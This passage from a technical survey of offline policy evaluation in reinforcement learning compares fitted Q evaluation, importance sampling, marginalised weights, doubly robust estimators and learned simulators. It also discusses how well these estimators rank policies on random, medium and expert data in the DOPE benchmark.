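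This suggests that the failures in the Gym experiments were largely the method's fault. The simulated physics is deterministic, and $C_\pi$ was about 2 when half the data came from the target policy. But the features fitted the true values only approximately. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $C_\pi=2$, a Bellman error of 0.1 can put the value estimate off by up to 14, which is more than the smallest value gap on Walker2d, about 5.

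When transitions are random, the squared Bellman error computed from the recorded data also includes variance from which next state happened to occur. Minimising it therefore favours functions that give the possible next states similar values, even when their true values differ.

Completeness removes this difficulty. Liu and colleagues extend a result by Duan and colleagues (2021) to show that if the function class is complete for every candidate policy and the data covers them all, FQE needs on the order of

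$$\frac{H^4\log(|\mathcal F|\,|\Pi|\,H/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to choose a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Here $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in the class, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. Doubling the horizon multiplies this requirement by about 16. In the lock, doubling the horizon squares the number of episodes needed.

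An evaluator can also replace completeness with stronger coverage. In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, Xie and Jiang (2020) assume realizability but not completeness, and require that no state be more than $C$ times as likely to follow any state and action as it is to appear in the data. If transitions are deterministic, each next state follows with certainty, so it must make up at least $1/C$ of the data, and there can be at most $C$ such states. The condition therefore suits very noisy systems, unlike the argument about the Bellman error, which suits deterministic ones.

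Whole trajectories can help if the assumptions about the function class are strong enough. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, lists a guarantee by Tkachuk and colleagues for learning a policy. It assumes data generated by policies, good coverage for all policies and a linear formula that fits every policy's Q-function. Under these assumptions, the loss from choosing an imperfect policy shrinks in proportion to $C^2d^2H^{7/2}/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. This doesn't contradict the negative results, because Wang, Foster and Kakade's construction has the linear formula but lacks coverage of the states, while Jia and colleagues' construction has coverage and trajectories but guarantees a fit only for the target policy.

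With a linear estimator, an evaluator can assess how hard the specific problem is instead of relying only on worst-case results. Perdomo and colleagues bound LSTD's error by a quantity proportional to $\sigma^{-2}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures how close the matrix that LSTD has to invert is to being singular. The evaluator can estimate $\sigma$ from the records. If $\sigma$ is half as large, the bound requires 16 times as many records for the same accuracy.

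For single decisions, *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) uses a new measure of coverage to give upper and lower limits that nearly match. But even the easiest problems need more data as the value gap shrinks. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) considers one decision between two actions, with uniformly random data and a formula that fits exactly. Even in this setting, any method that reliably finds an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best needs a number of records proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as much data.

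### Is ordering easier than estimating?

Ranking policies correctly doesn't require accurate estimates of their values, but Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing between policies takes almost as much data as estimating those values.

One direction is straightforward. An evaluator who can estimate every candidate's value to within $\varepsilon/2$ can pick the highest estimate and lose at most $\varepsilon$. For the other direction, Liu and colleagues turn any method for choosing between policies into a method for estimating values:

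1. Add a new starting state with two actions. The first pays a known reward $r$ and ends the episode. The second starts the original problem, in which the target policy takes over.
2. Ask the selection method which of the two is better.
3. If it chooses the target policy, treat $r$ as a lower limit on that policy's value. If it chooses the known reward, treat $r$ as an upper limit.
4. Set $r$ halfway between the current limits and repeat.

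Suppose values range from 0 to 100, the target policy is worth 62, and the selection method always picks an option within 2 points of the best. Given a choice between the target policy and a known reward $r$, it picks the policy at $r=50$ and the reward at $r=75$, so the search narrows to values between 50 and 75. At $r=62.5$, it may pick either because they differ by less than 2 points. After six comparisons, the remaining range is less than 2 points wide, and its midpoint is within 3 points of the policy's true value.

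The evaluator can reuse the same records for every comparison because the new starting state is fully known. A selection method that loses at most $\varepsilon$ gives an estimate within $1.5\,\varepsilon$. If the selection method fails with probability at most $\delta$, the estimate fails with probability at most $m\delta$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons. For values between 0 and $V_{\max}$, $m$ is about $\log_2(V_{\max}/\varepsilon)$. The new problem has only two more states and one more step than the original, so if estimating a policy's value takes exponentially many episodes, choosing between policies does too.

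The same limit applies to learning a good policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) adds a first decision to Jia and colleagues' construction, so that the best first action depends on which of two worlds is real. Finding a policy within 1/60 of the best then takes on the order of $2^H$ samples.

Even given the reduction, some pairs of policies may be easier to order than to evaluate. The reduction requires a selection method that works for every value of $r$, including values very close to the target policy's, but the two policies in a particular pair may differ much more in value.

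The known reward also shares nothing with the target policy, so errors in the two estimates can't cancel. Suppose instead that two policies both enter the 20-step lock and make the same choices there, but one first collects an extra reward of 0.2. A few records of the first step show which is better, although either policy's value remains uncertain until someone opens the lock. Liu and colleagues mention an even simpler case, in which all candidates have the same value, so any choice is correct.

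They also show that selection can become cheaper when each candidate policy comes with its own estimated Q-function. Their method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), chooses the candidate whose function comes closest to satisfying the equation for an optimal policy, without estimating any policy's value. It needs data that covers an optimal policy as well as all the candidates. At least one candidate's Q-function must also be nearly optimal, because the guaranteed loss is

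$$2H\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error from limited data and $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the smallest mean squared Bellman error among the candidates. More data for the selection reduces only $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$. With 20 steps, $C=4$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}=0.01$, the guarantee still allows a loss of 8 with unlimited data, when the total reward can be at most 20 if each step pays at most 1.

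IBES can also reject the best policy because of the scale of its Q-function. Multiplying the optimal Q-function by 100 doesn't change which actions score highest, but it makes the Bellman error very large. IBES would then rank a slightly noisy copy of the original function above the scaled one, even if the noise leads to worse actions. In tests on CartPole and Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upwards, IBES often selected better policies than FQE when there were few episodes. With more data, FQE did very well if the records covered all the candidates, and IBES did better when the records also included near-optimal behaviour.

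## Do importance weights or learned simulators separate policies better?

FQE and LSTD both need a formula for the value function, and most of the failures so far came from that formula. Importance sampling doesn't need one, and a learned simulator only needs a formula for what happens in a single step. But both of these methods have their own problems when the data comes from weak or random policies.

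### Reweighting whole trajectories

For importance sampling, the evaluator needs whole trajectories and the probability with which the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ chose each action. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the weight of a trajectory with $H$ steps is

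$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr_{\pi}(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi_b}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is the average of $w$ times the total reward $G$. Jiang and Xie note that it is right on average as long as the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action that the target policy might take. Its variance with $n$ trajectories is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2G^2]-(V^{\pi})^2}{n}$$

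Suppose there are two actions at every step. The target policy picks the better one with probability 0.9, and the random data contains it half the time. The ratio is 1.8 for the better action and 0.2 for the other, so its second moment is

$$0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2=1.64$$

Over 20 steps, the second moment of the importance weight is $1.64^{20}$, or about 19,800, so a million random episodes give about as much information as 50 episodes of the target policy. Over 40 steps, they give less information than one.

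In the hospital example, the reward is +100 or −100, so $G^2$ is always 10,000. This gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is more than the 10-point gap between the two policies. A million patients treated at random would not be enough to separate the policies reliably.

Nearly all of this variance comes from a few episodes. A typical random episode, with ten better and ten worse actions, has a weight of about 0.00004. An episode with 20 better actions has a weight of about 127,000. The target policy would produce such an episode 12 per cent of the time, and random behaviour about once in a million episodes. That one sequence of actions accounts for 78 per cent of the second moment. As with the 20-step lock, 39 per cent of datasets with a million episodes don't contain it. In those datasets the estimate looks more precise than it is, because the variance computed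 from the data is, on average, less than a quarter of the true variance.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the importance weight is 2.8 at 4 steps, 73,000 at 32 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the numbers often became too large for the computer to store.

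### When some of the data comes from the target policy

Now suppose a third of the episodes come from the target policy and the rest from random behaviour. The denominator of the weight is then the trajectory's probability under the mixture:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr_{\pi}(\tau)}{\tfrac13\Pr_{\pi}(\tau)+\tfrac23\Pr_{\text{random}}(\tau)}\le 3$$

The importance weight can't exceed 3, however long the episode is. Jiang and Xie point out that the second moment of an importance weight is never larger than the largest weight, so a million episodes give an effective sample size of at least 333,000.

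This is why importance sampling would have worked on the data from the Gym experiments, though rather trivially. If random behaviour practically never reproduces one of the target policy's trajectories, the target policy's own episodes get a weight of 3 and all the others get 0. The evaluator then just averages the returns that the target policy actually earned.

The evaluator also has to know that the data mixes whole episodes from different policies. An evaluator who treats the mixture as a single policy would estimate that it picks the better action 63 per cent of the time. Importance weights based on that figure average about 70 instead of 1, which makes the estimate of the new policy's value far too large.

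Mixing target-policy and random actions within episodes helps importance sampling much less than mixing whole episodes from the two policies. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* used robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps, with 90 per cent of the actions from the target policy and 10 per cent random. If the random actions occur independently, about one full-length episode in $6\times10^{45}$ has no random actions. The importance-sampling estimates tended to vanish or vary enormously, even though the estimator weighted each reward only by the actions up to that point.

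### Normalised, estimated and missing weights

A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns, but it introduces some bias. In long problems, one episode's weight can be much larger than all the others combined, which makes the estimate close to that episode's return. If the same episode dominates the weights for two target policies, they get nearly the same estimate even when their true values are very different.

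*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated language models that carry out tasks over many turns and found trajectory ratios spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Estimates from self-normalised weights had a rank correlation of zero with the true values on both household-task tests. The correlation was 0.90 or higher on three other tests, but the paper attributes the positive correlations to ties between numbers too small for the computer to store.

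Evaluators who don't know the behaviour probabilities usually fit a model that predicts the recorded actions. Small errors in these probabilities multiply across steps. If the estimate is 5 per cent too low at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2.8 times too large. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-Policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit such a model and limit the weights to between 0.9 and 1.1. This keeps the variance low but removes most of the correction.

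If the behaviour policy is deterministic, calculating the weight for any action it never takes means dividing by zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three products that a website can show in six orders. The old policy always uses the same order, and the new one uses it 10 per cent of the time. That order has a weight of 0.1. The other five weights are undefined, and the estimator in effect counts those orders as earning nothing. If every order earns 100, the estimate for the new policy is 10 instead of 100.

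With positive rewards, this bias favours policies that resemble the old one. With negative rewards, it favours policies that differ from the old one, because zero is higher than the true value, so a policy can look good merely because the data doesn't cover it.

Tanaka and colleagues avoid the problem by using the randomness of users' clicks. Even a product that always appears last gets some clicks, so the evaluator can compare how often users would click it under each policy. The method is unbiased if the old policy gives every relevant product some chance of a click, and if what a user does after clicking depends only on that product. Hospitals have no comparable randomness between the doctor's decision and the dose the patient gets.

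### Reweighting single steps

The product over steps is often unnecessary. If the patient's state in the two-action example never changes, it doesn't matter in which order the actions came. *Marginalised importance sampling* therefore gives each recorded step a single weight:

$$V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\big[w(s,a)\,r\big],\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) proposed an estimator of this kind in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. Its weights depend on how often each policy visits each state. With only one state, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and their second moment stays at 1.64 however long the episodes are. A million episodes of 20 steps then provide as much information as about 12 million steps from the target policy itself, compared with 50 episodes, or 1,000 steps, before.

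The largest of these weights is the coverage ratio $C_\pi$. For the 20-step lock it is still $2^{20}$, because only one sequence of actions leads to the last correct step. Marginalised weights therefore help when many histories lead to the same states, but not when the data rarely reaches the states that matter.

The evaluator can't compute these weights directly, because nobody has observed $d^{\pi}$. *DualDICE* (2019) finds them by choosing a function $\nu$ that minimises

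$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\big[x(s,a)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],\qquad x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

If we add up the discounted values of $x$ along the target policy's path, every term cancels except $\nu$ at the start. The second term therefore equals the average of $x$ under $d^{\pi}$. For each state and action, the objective is $\tfrac12 d^{D}x^2-d^{\pi}x$, which is smallest at $x=d^{\pi}/d^{D}$, the weight we want. The method uses recorded steps, starting states and the target policy, but not the behaviour policy's action probabilities. *GenDICE* (2020) extends the approach to problems without discounting.

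These methods assume that the data covers every state and action the target policy can reach, and that the function class can represent the weights. They can also be hard to train because their objective squares an average over next states, which causes the same difficulty as the squared Bellman error, so they usually train two functions against each other.

*Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that GenDICE had an RMSE of 59 on one sepsis simulator and 372 on another, over 50 runs each, and gives the target policy's true value as 0.833. A minority of runs with huge errors caused the high RMSEs, although the behaviour policy chose the best action most of the time.

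Missing coverage can be just as damaging. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) tests a method that stops following the target policy where that policy leaves the data. In one run, the error in the weights was 0.114 with stopping and about 14.5 billion without it. With stopping, the evaluator learns only the value of the covered part and an estimate of that part's size.

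Marginalised weights also require the recorded state to contain everything that matters, which trajectory weights don't if the behaviour policy's choices didn't depend on what is missing. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) proves that in some problems where the state is only partly observed and the behaviour policy uses its memory, the number of episodes any estimator needs grows exponentially with episode length. In the paper's example, the target policy is worth either 0.25 or 0.75, and every action has a probability of at least 1/6. By the paper's formula, estimating the value to within 1/8 with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 21,000 episodes when each has 20 steps, and at least 71 million when each has 40.

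### Combining weights with fitted values

A doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V=\hat Q(s,\pi(s))+w\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose a new rule always gives the higher dose, and doctors gave that dose to half of their patients. The rule's true value is 70, but the fitted model predicts 90. Patients who received the higher dose have a weight of 2, and the others have a weight of 0. The average correction is $0.5\times2\times(70-90)=-20$, which lowers the estimate from 90 to 70. If the model had been right, the corrections would have averaged zero, whatever the weights.

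Suppose the evaluator also has the wrong behaviour probability. If the evaluator believes that 80 per cent of patients received the higher dose, the weight is 1.25 and the estimate is 77.5, which is still closer than the model alone. If the evaluator believes it was 20 per cent, the weight is 5 and the estimate falls to 40, which is 30 points too low and a larger error than the model's.

For a sequence of decisions, Jiang and Li's estimator repeats the correction at every step, working backwards from the last:

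$$\hat V_t=\hat Q(s_t,\pi(s_t))+w_t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Doubly robust estimators also multiply the weights, so their variance can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even a perfect Q-function can't remove the variance due to chance. If each patient has an 85 per cent chance of survival and the outcome stays uncertain until the last of the 20 steps, perfect fitted values only reduce the standard deviation from 14 points to about 10, which still equals the gap between the two hospital policies. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that doubly robust methods have the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator as the amount of data grows without limit.

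*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) uses marginalised weights to avoid multiplying importance ratios across time steps. Its estimate is accurate if either the weights or the fitted values are accurate. With data from a weak policy, both are often inaccurate, because both need records from the states and actions that the target policy would reach. If the data lacks an action entirely, the estimate for that action is only the model's extrapolation.

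### How errors build up in a learned simulator

At each step in a learned simulator, the target policy chooses an action, and the fitted model supplies the next state and reward. The estimate is the average total reward over many runs.

A learned simulator is fitted to recorded next states, which stay the same throughout training, so it avoids FQE's problem of being fitted to its own changing estimates. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that one model can also evaluate every candidate policy, while FQE needs a new fit for each.

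Errors build up later, when each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the growth with two numbers. One is the largest error in a single step, $\epsilon$. The other, $L$, is the factor by which a small difference between two states can grow in one step. After $H$ steps, the error can be as large as

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^{H}-1}{L-1}$$

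With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.1$, this is 0.57 after 20 steps and 11.6 after 50. With $L=0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1. A simulator is therefore much safer to use for a system that settles after a disturbance than for a walking robot, which may fall over.

Jiang and Xie show that the value error shrinks as the data grows if the data covers the target policy and the candidate models include the true rule for how states change. This needs no completeness assumption, but including the true rule is a stronger requirement than including the correct Q-function.

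A model can also learn the opposite of what an action does. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a controller that keeps a ball near a height of 62.5. Apart from noise, the next height is the current height $y$ plus the push $a$, and the controller pushes by $a=(62.5-y)/15$. In the data, the next height is therefore about $62.5-14a$, so stronger pushes are followed by lower heights. A model trained on this data predicted that pushing harder would lower the ball. Its error was small on the controller's data but much larger for controllers that aimed at other heights.

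Records from a ward that gives more vasopressor to sicker patients could mislead a model in the same way. Random actions would break the link between state and action, so random data can be better for training a simulator than data from a competent policy, at least for the states that random behaviour reaches. Chen and colleagues instead choose an adversarial policy to expose the model's errors and give more weight to the records that policy would produce. This slightly increased the error on the original data but kept it at a similar level for the other controllers.

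### Autoregressive and diffusion models

Standard simulators predict all parts of the next state at once and treat their random variation as independent. The simulator built by Zhang and colleagues predicts the parts one at a time, each based on the ones before. They tested it on nine simulated control tasks with between 40,000 and 3 million recorded steps. Predicting the parts one at a time raised the rank correlation between estimated and true values from 0.08 to 0.57 on a task in which a robot finger turns an object, and from 0.35 to 0.90 for a running humanoid. The correlation hardly changed for a swimming fish (0.95 to 0.96), and it was negative on one task in which a robot arm has to insert a ball.

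Each model was chosen by how well it predicted records left out of training, which an evaluator can check without knowing any policy's value. This measure was a reasonable guide among good models but not among poor ones.

Other methods shorten the chain of predictions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) ends a simulated run when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic data, can generate many steps together. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) trains one on short stretches of recorded behaviour and joins the generated stretches end to end. During generation, it steers the model towards actions that are likely under the target policy and, less strongly, away from those likely under the behaviour policy.

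The error bound for this method includes the largest action ratio raised to the length of a stretch, not of the whole episode. Stretches of eight steps worked best in the paper's tests. If the largest ratio is 1.8, the factor is about 110 for eight steps and 127,000 for 20.

Goli and colleagues tested the method on data from partly trained policies for three simulated robots, with ten target policies per robot and episodes of 768 steps. The table gives the rank correlations.

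| Estimator | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Importance sampling | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Marginalised weights | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| One-step simulator | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

STITCH-OPE ranked the policies most accurately on two of the three robots and almost as accurately as the best method on the third. But it didn't always pick the best policy. On HalfCheetah, its normalised regret@1 was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for importance sampling and less than 0.01 for marginalised weights.

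In a separate test on Hopper, importance sampling had the second-lowest error of six estimators over 128 steps, but the second-highest over 256 or more. STITCH-OPE had the lowest error at every length up to 1,000 steps, though its error also grew with length. Goli and colleagues warn that STITCH-OPE can generate impossible trajectories if the behaviour policy never takes many of the target policy's actions.

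Liu, Xiong and colleagues built a diffusion simulator for language-model agents. The simulator generates a compressed version of each new observation, such as a web page, and the agent then chooses its next action. They trained it only on records of another model doing tasks such as answering questions, shopping and household chores. Its average rank correlation over six tests was 0.82, compared with 0.48 for self-normalised weights, 0.10 for FQE, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling.

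These tests were small and fairly easy. Five of the six compared only five policies, all versions of one agent, made to act at random 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. Two different agents of similar quality would be harder to rank. For one of the household tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00.

### Video simulators for robots

Some groups now evaluate robot policies inside video-generation models. The policy chooses an action from a generated image, and the model generates what the camera would show next. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, lists several such systems, including one that Choromanski, Devin and colleagues built at Google and described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025).

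*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) used a vision-language model to judge from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator tended to underestimate policies when their actions were common in the training data and overestimate them when their actions were unfamiliar. It still ranked the tested policies correctly, but this bias could reverse the order of two policies that are close in value, because it favours the one the data covers less.

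The ranking can also depend on how many refinement steps the model uses to generate each image. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies on 17 tasks inside five video models. With just two refinement steps, models trained only to reconstruct images ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. Models whose training also accounted for how scenes change over time kept the correct order.

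*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) further trained a video model on its own multi-step predictions and compared three policies on three tasks. Both the original and the retrained model made the tasks too easy, but the retrained model's ranking of the policies by progress was closer to the ranking on the real robot. The real ranking was itself uncertain because it was based on five attempts per policy on each task. According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), most earlier work shows that video models can evaluate policies, but not which designs do so reliably.

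## How well do estimators rank policies on data from random, medium and expert behaviour?

Most of the tests described so far used a single kind of data. Fu and colleagues built DOPE (Deep Off-Policy Evaluation), a benchmark in which estimators rank the same policies using data from several sources. Each task comes with recorded data and between 10 and 96 candidate policies. Fu and colleagues measured each policy's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes.

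### The two parts of DOPE

The first part has nine simulated control tasks from RL Unplugged, a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The tasks range from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The data comes from agents learning by trial and error, so it includes good and bad episodes from many stages of training. Fu and colleagues trained the candidate policies offline on the same data that the estimators would use. This should keep distribution shift low, because the data covers many states and actions and the candidates learned to act from it.

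The second part uses the D4RL datasets, which include data from random policies, trained policies and human demonstrations. The candidate policies learned separately by trial and error, so they may act quite differently from the policies in the data. Four of the tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) have 11 candidates each, which are snapshots of an agent taken at even intervals during training and range from random to expert performance.

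Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 on the first part and 0.25 on the second, but don't say which estimator these figures are for. The medians over all tasks show that the correlation did not always drop.

| Estimator | RL Unplugged | D4RL |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Marginalised weights (DICE) | −0.11 | −0.19 |
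| Marginalised weights (variational power method) | 0.01 | −0.05 |

FQE did far better than importance sampling on RL Unplugged but worse on D4RL. Fu and colleagues suspect that importance sampling suffered from the unusual relation between the RL Unplugged data and the candidate policies. In their experience, every method works better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy, whereas the RL Unplugged data comes from a mixture of many training stages. The best method on RL Unplugged was an autoregressive simulator, with a median of 0.90. They list no simulator results for D4RL.

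### Random, medium and expert data

D4RL has up to five datasets for each of the four locomotion tasks. The *random* data comes from an untrained policy, the *medium* data from a partly trained one, and the *expert* data from a fully trained one. *Medium-expert* mixes medium and expert data. *Medium-replay* contains the data an agent collected while training to the medium level.

The table shows how well FQE ranked the 11 candidates. Each cell gives rank correlation, then regret@1. Regret is scaled from 0 for choosing the best candidate to 1 for choosing the worst. A dash marks a result that Fu and colleagues don't list.

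| Task | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.11 / 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.36 | – / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.12 |
| Ant | 0.04 / 0.28 | 0.57 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.12 | 0.37 / 0.36 | −0.13 / 0.43 |
| Hopper | −0.11 / 0.36 | – | −0.29 / 0.32 | – | −0.33 / 0.41 |
| Walker2d | 0.21 / 0.15 | −0.19 / 0.24 | −0.09 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.06 |

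On random data, FQE's ranking was close to chance in all four tasks. This is a poor result because the candidate policies range from random to expert, so some should be easy to tell apart. The other estimators did no better. Across all five estimators and four tasks, the highest rank correlation on random data was 0.27 and the average was −0.07.

Expert data was hardly more useful overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.04 across the same estimators and tasks. FQE's best and worst results in the table both came from expert data, with 0.78 on HalfCheetah and −0.33 on Hopper. On Relocate, where a robot hand moves a ball to a target, FQE had a rank correlation of −0.57 on expert data and ranked the worst candidate policy highest.

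Random and expert data probably lead to ranking errors for opposite reasons. Random data contains little of what a good policy would do, so the estimates for good candidates are mostly extrapolation. The estimates for bad candidates are unreliable with expert data, because a fully trained policy rarely does what a bad one would. Either error can spoil a ranking that includes both good and bad candidates.

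More varied data could give better rankings. Medium-replay results are available for three of the tasks, and on each the best of the five estimators had a rank correlation between 0.57 and 0.65. But the best estimator was importance sampling on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and FQE on Ant. An evaluator who doesn't know the policies' true values can't tell which estimator to trust, and choosing FQE on Walker2d would have given a correlation of −0.19.

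### How much of this could be chance?

With only 11 policies, a rank correlation is a noisy measure. The values in the table mostly have standard deviations between 0.25 and 0.4. An estimator that ordered $N$ policies at random would have a correlation of zero on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

which is 0.32 for 11 policies. A random order would give a correlation beyond about 0.62 in one direction or the other roughly once in 20 times. Only three of FQE's 17 correlations in the table are that high: expert and medium-expert data on HalfCheetah, and medium data on Ant.

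So the table can't show, for example, that expert data is better than random data on Walker2d, where the correlation is 0.35 with expert data and 0.21 with random data. Averages over several tasks are somewhat more reliable. On HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d, FQE's average correlation was 0.41 with medium-expert data and 0.05 with random data. But if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.27, so even this could be due to chance.

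The RL Unplugged results are firmer because many of those tasks have far more candidates. Their standard deviations are mostly around 0.1 or less.

### Where the measures disagree

The regret figures make random data look much less harmful. The next table averages regret@1 over the four locomotion tasks.

| Estimator | Random | Medium | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Doubly robust | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
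| Importance sampling | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Marginalised weights (DICE) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Marginalised weights (variational power method) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

All five estimators had higher regret on random data than on expert data, though the difference for FQE was very small. If the values of the 11 candidates were evenly spaced, picking one at random would give an average regret of 0.5. FQE's 0.29 would then be clearly better than guessing, even though its full ranking was close to chance. But an agent's performance often levels off late in training, so many of the candidate snapshots may be nearly as good as the best one. In that case, the average regret of a random pick would be below 0.5, and FQE's advantage would shrink.

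On individual datasets, an estimator's rank correlation can be a poor guide to its regret. On HalfCheetah with expert data, FQE had a rank correlation of 0.78 and importance sampling had 0.01, yet their regrets were similar, at 0.12 and 0.15. On Ant with medium-expert data, FQE ranked the policies moderately well (0.37), but the policy it chose had a regret of 0.36.

Absolute error is an even worse guide to ranking. FQE's average error was smaller on random data than on expert data in all four tasks. On HalfCheetah, switching from expert to random data reduced the error from 1,031 to 938, but the rank correlation also fell, from 0.78 to −0.11. On Relocate with expert data, importance sampling had the largest average error of the five estimators (2,731) but also the best rank correlation (0.52) and the lowest regret (0.18).

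FQE had the lowest average regret across all 39 D4RL datasets, at 0.29 against 0.30 for importance sampling, and Fu and colleagues report it as the best method on regret. But importance sampling had the lower median regret, at 0.18 against 0.24. It more often chose a policy close to the best, but its bad choices had high regret. With random data, its regret was 0.05 on Hopper and 0.74 on Walker2d.

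### Two ways to get the order wrong

Fu and colleagues plotted estimated against true values on RL Unplugged for two of the stronger methods, the autoregressive simulator and a version of FQE that predicts a distribution of returns. On the tasks where the simulator did worse, it gave all the policies similar values. Where FQE did worse, it greatly overestimated the bad policies. FQE ranked policies better on a task in which a robot arm inserts a ball, with a rank correlation of 0.63 against the simulator's −0.33, but the simulator did better on the swimming fish task, with 0.96 against 0.59.

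When all the estimates are close together, an evaluator can see this and decide not to rely on their order, but an overrated bad policy may appear to lead by a wide margin. On the running humanoid, a simpler version of FQE had a regret@5 of 0.99, so even the best of the five policies it ranked highest was almost as bad as the worst candidate. Importance sampling, which did badly on most of the other tasks, had a rank correlation of 0.91 on this one.

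An estimator can give policies similar values and still rank them roughly correctly. In one household-task test by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, who built the diffusion simulator for language-model agents, the agent's true success rate fell from 15.3 per cent to zero as they made it act more randomly. The simulator's estimates stayed between 0.537 and 0.554. It correctly ranked the two best versions first and second, but it rated the fully random agent slightly above the half-random one, which sometimes succeeded.

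They also found no consistent relation between the simulator's prediction losses on held-out records and the accuracy of its value estimates. A simulator that predicts the records well may therefore still give estimates that fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones.

### Changing only the distance between the policies

D4RL's expert data comes from a better policy than its random data, but it is also narrower and covers different states. Voloshin and colleagues designed their tests to vary one factor at a time. They compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from a small graph to Enduro, an Atari driving game, and generated new data for each experiment.

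They directly control the distance between the behaviour and target policies. In the simplest case, both policies ignore the state and choose between two actions with fixed probabilities. In other cases, both follow a trained policy but take a random action a chosen share of the time.

A small change in these probabilities can matter a great deal for importance sampling. Suppose an episode has 16 steps, one of the lengths used in the graph environment, and the target policy picks the first action 80 per cent of the time. If the behaviour policy picks it 60 per cent of the time, the second moment of the trajectory weight is

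$$\left(\frac{0.8^2}{0.6}+\frac{0.2^2}{0.4}\right)^{16}\approx 12$$

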